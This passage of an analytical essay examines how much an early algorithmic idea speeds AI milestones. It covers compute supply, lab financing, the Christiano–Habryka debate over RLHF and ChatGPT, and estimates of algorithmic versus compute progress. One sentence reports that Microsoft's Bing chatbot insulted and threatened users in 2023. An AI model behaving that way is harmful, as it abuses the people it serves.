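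After sales growth slows, the installed stock of AI compute keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because each year's sales are still large compared with all earlier sales. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7 times. The gap has since narrowed, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in capacity at 2.6 times.

AI compute can grow this quickly even though TSMC's total capacity has usually grown by less than 10% a year, partly because each new generation of chips is more powerful. For instance, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled. TSMC also puts most of its new capacity into advanced processes, and it expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027.

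AI has also taken over production that once served other products, and this can't continue indefinitely. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones. Even if it took all of TSMC's current business, the category's revenue would rise by less than half. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in AI compute has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

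A lead in ideas also shrinks more slowly when research input across the whole field grows more slowly. If that input grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as chip sales, 40% of a lead would remain after one year and 16% after two. At the fourfold growth in the earlier example, 25% would remain after one year and about 6% after two.

### One company can grow faster than the total

Even when the world total is fixed, one lab can get more compute by taking a larger share, as OpenAI has done. Its computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its computing power grew even faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more with each watt. During 2025, OpenAI's compute rose from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than a fourfold increase, while the world's stock tripled.

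Chips can also pass from one user to another without being sold. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent much of it out. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, so rivals can't use those chips until the contracts end. But competitors do make deals with each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by its rival SpaceXAI.

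Colossus 1 is also the best-known case of unusually fast construction. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, said it built the first phase in 122 days. It set up the data center in a former appliance factory and ran gas turbines on site while it waited for more power from the grid. The site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025.

By building Colossus 1 so quickly, xAI showed that a determined company can greatly shorten the wait for a building and for power, but the project did not speed up chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.47 million H100 and H200 chips in the second half of 2024. The second 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 were about 7% of that, and other buyers would presumably have taken them if xAI had not.

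Other operators have since built very large sites. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, somewhat faster than worldwide chip sales have grown. This matters for large training runs because a company can have a lot of compute in one place even when the total has grown no faster than planned.

An early idea could therefore bring a milestone forward by shifting chips to the lab that had the idea. In the invented market, that lab bought over 75% more chips, even though the world total rose by only 2%. If its training compute rose in the same proportion, and its effective compute was growing at the rate in the earlier example, it would reach its next milestone about 66 days sooner.

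When a lab that finds an idea early outbids others for chips, the effect on when the world reaches the milestone depends on who gives up the chips. If they would have gone to companies that use them to recommend videos, no competitor at the frontier falls behind, and the milestone comes sooner. If they would have gone to a rival that was about to get there first, the milestone may come no sooner, or even later. US export controls also limit Chinese labs' purchases of advanced chips, so finding an idea early does less to help them get compute.

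The lab that finds a method first may not keep its larger share of chips, either. Once other labs have the method, each chip becomes more valuable to them, and they can bid up the price of the next batch. The first lab keeps the chips it already bought, which can stay useful for years. But if its fleet would have grown fourfold a year anyway, extra chips that add 10% to the fleet today add only 2.5% a year later. To keep a larger share, the lab has to keep buying more chips than it otherwise would have, which requires a lasting source of extra money.

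## How an AI advance can draw in money and change the hardware schedule

A lab can get that money from customers or investors, and a good enough idea may attract both. When the idea improves a product, revenue and expectations rise, and companies order more hardware, which arrives months or years later. The extra chips then allow larger training runs and more experiments, which can improve the product again. If an early idea starts this loop sooner, the hardware also arrives sooner, and the main reason to expect the head start to fade no longer applies.

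A head start usually affects when the loop between AI advances and hardware investment begins, not whether it does. For example, the safety team's January paper can bring any resulting hardware orders forward by about six months at most.

### From an idea to a data center

Turning an idea into a successful product can take years. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI published an early version in 2017, and an OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. ChatGPT, which used the technique, came out in November 2022.

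UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers could probably respond so fast because they still had plenty of capacity to shift from other products. They have much less of that capacity now.

More recently, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand surged for models that write code and carry out long tasks. In April the company committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The two companies aimed to have 1 gigawatt running by the end of the year.

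Anthropic also needed chips sooner than that. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its sister site, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI notes is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. This spending included $5 billion of short-term commitments, priced much higher than similar compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. A single lab can therefore turn revenue into compute within months, but largely by moving chips away from other users.

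AI companies can order hardware based on revenue they expect but don't yet have. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers and chips when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost all of that sum to debt. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

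The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, some 20 months after Anthropic announced the plan. So if an idea had persuaded lenders to fund more hardware in late 2025, much of that hardware would have been added in 2026 and 2027, provided that suppliers could make it.

By November 2026, Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing very fast, so news that changes its growth forecasts can matter more than its current sales. Investors are more patient with some companies than with others. After the April 2026 earnings reports, Meta's shares fell sharply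 over its AI spending plans, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose on strong cloud sales, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026).

### How much the leading labs spend

Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent roughly $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and almost $10 billion in the third. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

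Revenue has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. Customers can now pay for a much larger share of the hardware than they could when ChatGPT came out.

Some of the spending does nothing for research. Using reporting by The Information, Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for research and development, including training, and $2.7 billion for running models for users. A popular product may slow research at first if a lab has to move chips from experiments to serving customers until more chips arrive.

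### The argument over ChatGPT

Safety researchers disagree about how much RLHF contributed to this. The most detailed exchange was between Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before leaving in 2021, defended that work as a necessary step towards harder alignment problems and argued that it had done little to speed up AI.

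Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of this to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano disputed that. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good dialogue, would have had a very similar effect. He pointed to comparisons he had seen of two OpenAI models, which found a real but modest difference between text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF.

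Habryka replied that good examples for supervised training would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or controversial things. Another participant suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which companies care about when deciding whether to release a product.

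Microsoft's Bing chatbot is weak evidence about how a careful supervised version of ChatGPT would have done. It insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, and Habryka argued that this showed a chatbot without RLHF was too unreliable to sell. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess. The chatbot also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. One commenter noted that it repeated itself more than older models trained without RLHF, which poor training data could explain.

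They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano said the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He was also confident that someone else at OpenAI, most likely John Schulman's team, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not find this reassuring, because safety concerns motivated Schulman too. The only other lab he knew of with an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He wanted an example of a team that had developed RLHF without influence from the people whose impact he and Christiano were debating.

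### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first found $10 billion unreasonable because, if GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and other causes were all credited this generously, their effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later corrected his arithmetic in Habryka's favor. The variances of independent causes add, and variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each account for swings of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

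Much of the remaining gap came from different definitions of investment. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200–500 billion. He guessed that investment varies by about half from year to year and that products explain half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of this amount for its effect to be $10 billion. Another commenter thought Habryka's totals were far too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies.

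Using Habryka's definition, Christiano was happy to accept an estimate of a 2–5% increase in investment. He estimated that this much extra investment would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He put the effect of the entire ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

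Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought advanced AI 8–16 weeks closer. He thought the money it attracted would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI investment does, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important. He saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race much more than this average estimate suggests. He also worried that having Google and Microsoft in the race would make AI harder to regulate.

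So the two ended up a few months apart at most, after starting with what looked like a much larger disagreement.

### The guesses after almost four years

Christiano's conversion from money to time agrees well with the simple model with fourfold annual growth, in which a lasting 1% increase in research input and training compute brings milestones forward by about 2.6 days. A 2% increase brings them forward by about 5 days, and a 5% increase by about 13. This assumes that 5% more money buys 5% more compute, which overstates the gain when factories are full.

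Habryka's total for 2023 now looks too high. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since that release and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025. That growth rate implies about $170 billion for 2023, including buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. If the AI total was around $100 billion, then $10 billion was a 10% increase. In the same model, a lasting 10% increase saves about 25 days, which is towards the top of Christiano's range for the whole release.

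But investment has grown so much since 2023 that a fixed sum is a poor measure of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars moved forward in time, and how far. When spending grows 70% a year, starting the boom one week earlier raises spending at every later date by about 1%. The large cloud companies' capital spending from 2023 to 2026 comes to roughly $1.7 trillion, so a 1% increase is about $17 billion. If ChatGPT brought the boom forward by even a week, and all later spending moved with it, Habryka's $10 billion was too low.

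GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have attracted investors anyway, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most about 15 weeks, which is near the top of Habryka's range. The figure is probably lower, since some of the growth in 2023 came from products and plans that predated ChatGPT, and chip factories could not have met all the demand 15 weeks sooner. It would be higher if GPT-4 had also needed a polished chatbot to impress investors. In either case, RLHF contributed less to the speedup than ChatGPT did, unless nothing else could have made the chatbot usable.

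The size of the boom doesn't show who was right, because it would have been large in both histories. But it does make a mistake more serious, since a week's delay in 2023 would have moved far more money than either of them was discussing.

The hardware lead from an early boom may fade, much as a lead in ideas does, but later. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and that capital spending already takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. If spending can't rise much further until AI itself makes the economy grow faster, a history in which the boom began 15 weeks early would reach that ceiling first, and the other history would then catch up. After that, the two would differ only in the older chips that the early spending bought, which matter less each year.

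### Investment in economic models

*GATE* builds the loop between AI progress and investment into its economic model instead of adding it afterwards. A single planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, which includes chips, hardware research and software research. As effective compute grows, AI can automate more tasks, which raises output. The planner then has more to invest and more reason to invest it in AI.

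A better algorithm has an immediate effect in this model, because it makes every existing chip more productive, while better hardware helps only with new chips. If the planner responds by buying more compute, the cost rises steeply. Let g be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. From GATE's cost equation, the last unit bought costs

ordinary price × (1 + a × g)^(χ − 1)

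where a and χ describe how severe the bottlenecks are. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. As an illustration, take a = 0.5 and χ = 3. Adding as much compute as already exists within a year pushes the cost of the last unit to 2.25 times the ordinary price. Adding twice as much pushes it to four times, and the total bill nearly triples.

The planner therefore has a strong reason to spread extra purchases over several years. But GATE uses these costs to represent slow factory construction, so a planner who pays enough gets the compute at once. A real buyer may have to wait for a fab to be built, however much they pay, so GATE probably makes the loop too fast over a year or two.

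GATE also leaves out the part of the loop that Christiano and Habryka argued about most. In its basic version, the planner knows in advance how much work each level of effective compute will automate. The release of ChatGPT would not surprise this planner, who would already have been investing. In an optional version, investors are uncertain and revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do. Uncertainty tends to hold investment down, so an early demonstration could raise it by removing doubt. This version is closer to what happened in 2023, but a single planner still can't represent Google and Microsoft spending more because each fears the other.

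### When an advance lowers expected demand

An AI advance could also delay the hardware schedule. If a new method lets companies do the same work with half the chips, they may order fewer, and chipmakers may build less capacity. Discovering the method earlier would then make these cuts happen earlier too.

In January 2025, investors feared that an AI advance would reduce demand for chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivaled leading American systems at reasoning, and had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion.

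Cheaper AI can raise or lower demand for chips, depending on how much more AI people use. Suppose a method doubles the work each chip can do and the price of that work halves. If usage rises by half, companies need only three quarters as many chips. If usage triples, they need one and a half times as many. Demand for chips rises whenever usage more than doubles. Economists call this kind of increase in resource use after an efficiency gain the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

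Spending on data centers did not fall after the DeepSeek scare. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found that large cloud operators' capital spending reached $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. Their spending over the latest four quarters had also grown 72% from the previous four, so the growth rate shows no sign of a cutback or a surge.

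That is limited evidence about DeepSeek's own effect, because companies had ordered much of the equipment before January and nobody can observe what they would have spent without R1. Spending over a longer period fits the Jevons explanation better than the fear of a glut. Fortune reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could spend more than $700 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes this to usage rising faster than computing costs are falling, even though those costs are falling quickly.

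*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026. With customers already waiting for capacity, a method that halved the cost of running a model would probably let labs serve more of them and give lenders another reason to finance the next data center. A similar method could discourage investment if chips were sitting idle and investors already doubted that the spending would pay off.

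## How much AI progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute

The money that an AI advance attracts mostly buys compute, while the head start itself supplies ideas. How much time either one saves depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. In the earlier example, algorithms accounted for 56% of the growth in effective compute, but that figure relied on a very uncertain estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. Epoch AI found that published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year when their error bars are included.

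### How researchers split the growth

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so researchers need a way to separate the two. Most of them collect data on many past models and fit an equation such as

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here C is a model's training compute, k is how strongly capability depends on it, and b covers everything else that improves the model, including better training data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach last year's capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

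The last step is to compare the logarithm of this factor with the logarithm of compute growth, as in the calculation of the 56% share.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes gains from 2012 to 2023 of about 22,000 times from algorithms and about 10^7 times from compute. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 4.34 and 7, which add up to 11.34, so on a log scale algorithms supplied 38% of the growth (4.34/11.34) and compute supplied 62%. Comparing the raw factors would understate the contribution of algorithms, because 22,000 is only 0.2% of ten million, yet a lab using 2012 methods in 2023 would have needed 22,000 times as much compute to keep up.

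### Estimates from past models

The 22,000-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They then fitted an equation relating this performance to model size, amount of training data and publication date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3.

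Their equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods on any given date, which is clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can distort the result. Labs test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use in a large run. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, some of the methods' effect is counted as an effect of data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods let a lab use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

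Whitfill also compared how much extra data helps in the fitted equation with how much it helps in controlled experiments, where all the models use the same methods. The exponent for data was about 0.04 in the equation and 0.37 in the experiments. If this bias caused the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, and the algorithmic share for 2012 to 2023 would fall from 38% to about 6%.

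Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues thought the difference came from the sizes of the models in their data. But one of their co-authors, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Comparing models that share a recipe but differ in size partly avoids this problem, because their differences should come mostly from compute. Epoch AI took this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold estimate. It combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It then measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about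 six.

Each Llama family contained only four models, and the estimates differ between families. The first Llama models imply a gain of five times a year, Llama 2 four times, and Llama 3.1 twenty times. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

The choice of model family affects the algorithmic share less than it affects the yearly multiple. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units of capability a year, and the central estimate attributes 0.297 of those units, or 54%, to algorithms. Using one family at a time gives between 47% and 73%. The Llama 3.1 models gained less capability from each doubling of compute, so a given improvement in b is worth a larger multiple of compute. Growth in actual compute is also worth less capability, but the effect on the share is much smaller than the effect on the multiple. The statistical error still allows a share anywhere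 from 9% to 89%.

#### The frontier and the models catching up

Much higher estimates come from measuring how quickly others can reproduce a capability after someone first reaches it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took several scores on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked how the smallest amount of training compute needed to reach each score changed among models released between 2023 and 2025. This amount fell about 60-fold a year in a weighted average of the trends, and 16-fold a year in the median trend.

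As a check, MIRI's post compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. That fits very fast algorithmic progress, although the newer model used far more computation when answering.

Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its outputs, and they know the capability is possible. A lab trying to build the first model of its kind has neither advantage. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how much sooner an early idea would bring the next frontier model, though it does suggest that a leading lab can lose its lead quickly.

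Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone analysis, objected that MIRI's result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Shah argued that both had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily reach the same scores with much less. When the post's author removed both models and reran the analysis, the weighted average fell only to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought it significant that removing two models cut the estimate by a quarter.

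Shah had other reasons to think the figures were too high. Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves, and reasoning models do more computation while answering, which isn't counted in training compute. Still, Shah's estimates were fairly close to those of the post's author. Shah's prediction implied that the compute needed for one particular score would fall by about 13 times in the year to September 2026, while the post's author expected 20. Shah also agreed that three times a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

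The best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 review is that better algorithms make training as a whole 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50 times. This is a personal judgment, not the output of a new statistical model. It is higher than Ho and colleagues' estimate partly because they measured only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when labs turned to this kind of training. Nobody can measure its efficiency well because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

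The estimates all suggest that methods and data improve quickly, probably severalfold each year, but they don't establish whether algorithms or compute contributed more to AI progress.

### What experiments add

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain between them. According to Epoch AI's review, their designs differ too little for that to be plausible. Better training data could account for much of the gap.

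*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separately measured the gains from better recipes for building a model and from better training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a publicly known recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data, and compared the results.

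In training runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better models a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The two gains were mostly independent, so the newer models helped even with older data.

Together, the two give a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is much slower than most estimates from past models. But the experiment covers only pretraining with public methods, and labs also have private methods and data. Its largest runs also used only one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

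Patel and Han still think model research mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. Bigger models can run out of memory, train too slowly or become unstable, and researchers have spent much of their effort removing these obstacles. An experiment with small models measures little of the benefit of that work. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. The relative importance of better data and better models could therefore be quite different at the frontier.

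A new architecture and a better way to filter text both lower the compute needed for a given capability, so finding either one early gives a similar head start. Other labs may find the filtering method more easily, since a lab can test many ways of selecting data by training small models and comparing the results.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured models' usefulness at work instead of their benchmark scores. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others each received one of 13 language models at random. Each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by about 8%.

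Merali attributes 56% of this gain to compute and 44% to algorithms. The calculation uses the finding that people finished about 6% faster with models trained on ten times the compute. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which by this measure accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3-point annual gain. Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms. These rounded figures give a split of 58% to 42%, which also appears in the paper.

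Random assignment makes the overall gain from newer models fairly convincing, but it doesn't make the split between algorithms and compute reliable. The estimate of compute's effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p ≈ 0.31). Merali also didn't hold the release date fixed, so the estimate may include some of the benefit of newer methods. The algorithmic share is the remainder, so it includes any error in the compute estimate and anything users learned about working with AI.

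### Anthropic's disclosure

Outside researchers usually have to guess how much compute a company used, and a wrong guess makes their estimate of algorithmic progress wrong as well. Suppose a lab's effective compute grows 1,000-fold over a few years. If outsiders think its training compute grew 40-fold, they will attribute the remaining factor of 25 to algorithms, which is 47% of the growth on a log scale. If training compute really grew only 10-fold, algorithms contributed a factor of 100, or 67%.

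In December 2026, Anthropic's McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute that goes into the company's models, according to 机器之心. Most of the 2026 Claude models reportedly used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which let models do more with the same compute or less. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains implies a share above one half but gives no exact figure.

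A forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that the limit applies only to "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. He had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he lowered that guess after the announcement.

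A training run of 10^26 operations is now a small part of Anthropic's spending. Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140–210 million at $2 to $3 an hour. By You's figures, Anthropic spent about 50 to 70 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic uses much of the rest to serve customers, but it also uses some to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. That helps explain why Kaplan still values compute so highly.

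### Why the shares don't identify the cause

Economists use a similar method, called growth accounting, to study whole economies. They estimate how much growth came from more machines and workers, and credit the rest to productivity. The result does not explain why productivity rose. If companies learned to work better by using their new machines, productivity would have grown less without the machines, even though the accounts list their contributions separately.

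The same can happen in AI. In the example with sixfold algorithmic progress and fourfold compute growth, compute accounts for 44% of progress. But if labs expand their research compute at the same rate as their training compute, and algorithms keep improving only because of the extra experiments, then slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half the logarithmic rate, algorithmic progress would eventually fall from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year. Total progress would halve, but algorithms would still account for 56% of it and compute for 44%. If compute stopped growing, all long-run progress in the model would stop, even though compute growth accounts for less than half of it.

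A commenter on the forum post *revisiting algorithmic progress* also argues that algorithmic progress is really compute progress, because breakthroughs come from large numbers of experiments, and that it will stagnate once compute does. The accounting figures can't confirm or refute this, because they would be the same if researchers had found every improvement with pencil and paper while compute happened to grow.

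The effects of better algorithms and more compute are especially hard to separate in the historical data because compute grew steadily. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes, so gains that depend on compute look much like gains that come with time. This includes gains from methods that help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that how much of the gain from these methods counts as algorithmic depends on how one measures progress.

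Algorithms can also cause growth in compute. A method that keeps very large training runs stable lets labs use more chips, and a better product brings in money to buy them. Growth accounting attributes the resulting increase to compute, although it would not have happened without the algorithmic improvement. The true contribution of algorithms could be larger or smaller than the share attributed to them.

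Credit is also hard to divide among individual ideas, because their benefits overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that several improvements together produced a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold. A researcher who adds one of these improvements to an old system will therefore measure a larger benefit than one who removes it from a modern system containing the others. Both measurements are correct, but a head start on an idea is worth more when the other improvements are not yet in use.

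Tadepalli gives a recent example of how much the share of progress credited to one cause can depend on what the calculation includes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more compute for them. Once the calculation includes that extra compute, the share attributed to AI falls below 50%. The two calculations differ in what they count as AI's own effect, and someone who wants to know what limiting research compute would do needs the one that includes the extra compute.

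When progress requires both algorithms and compute, their causal shares don't have to add up to 100%. If a model needs both a new data center and a new method, removing either would prevent it, so each is responsible for the whole result. A lab couldn't use any split between the two to work out how much time it would save by getting one early.

### What the shares imply for a head start

The shares can still be used to estimate how much a lead in ideas is worth before it begins to shrink, provided that compute keeps growing at its usual rate and methods can substitute for it. The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress. The third column is for a lead across the whole algorithmic frontier, and the last is for a single method that halves the compute needed, like the one in the January paper.

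| Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share | Initial gain from a six-month lead | Initial gain from one twofold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 33% | 2.0 months | 122 days |
| 3x | 44% | 2.7 months | 102 days |
| 6x | 56% | 3.4 months | 80 days |
| 10x | 62% | 3.7 months | 69 days |
| 50x | 74% | 4.4 months | 48 days |

The rates span Epoch AI's 80% interval, a 25-fold difference, but the value of a six-month lead only slightly more than doubles across that range. If research input grows fourfold a year, waiting one year has a larger effect, reducing every figure in the third column to about a quarter. Someone deciding whether to publish a method would therefore learn more from a good estimate of how fast research is speeding up than from a better estimate of the algorithmic share.

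The last two columns also move in opposite directions. When algorithms improve quickly, getting six months of algorithmic progress early makes a large difference. But a single method that gives a fixed improvement is then a smaller part of the field's yearly progress, so having it early saves less time. A large algorithmic share is therefore no reason to expect a typical paper to speed up AI more.

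A head start may not last even if algorithms account for a large share of AI progress. Suppose a lab's training runs stay at 10^26 FLOP for several years, so all growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, while its research input grows fourfold a year because it keeps buying chips for experiments. A six-month lead in ideas would at first bring a milestone forward by six months. It would bring forward a milestone a year away by about six weeks, and one two years away by about 11 days. Compute would still set the pace, through the experiments used to improve algorithms instead of through larger final training runs.

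The result changes if the extra research compute doesn't speed up the search. With flat research input, the same lab would keep its six-month lead, and the algorithmic share would again be 100%. Researchers cannot use past shares to tell these two cases apart. They have to find out how much sooner a lab makes a discovery when it has more compute for experiments.

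## Ideas that pay off only at large scale

The calculations so far use a fixed compute-equivalent gain for each method. But some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which changes how much a head start on them helps.

### How a gain can grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a scale-dependent improvement is a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If one lab trains a model with the new method using C FLOP, a lab using the old method needs f(C) × C FLOP to match it.

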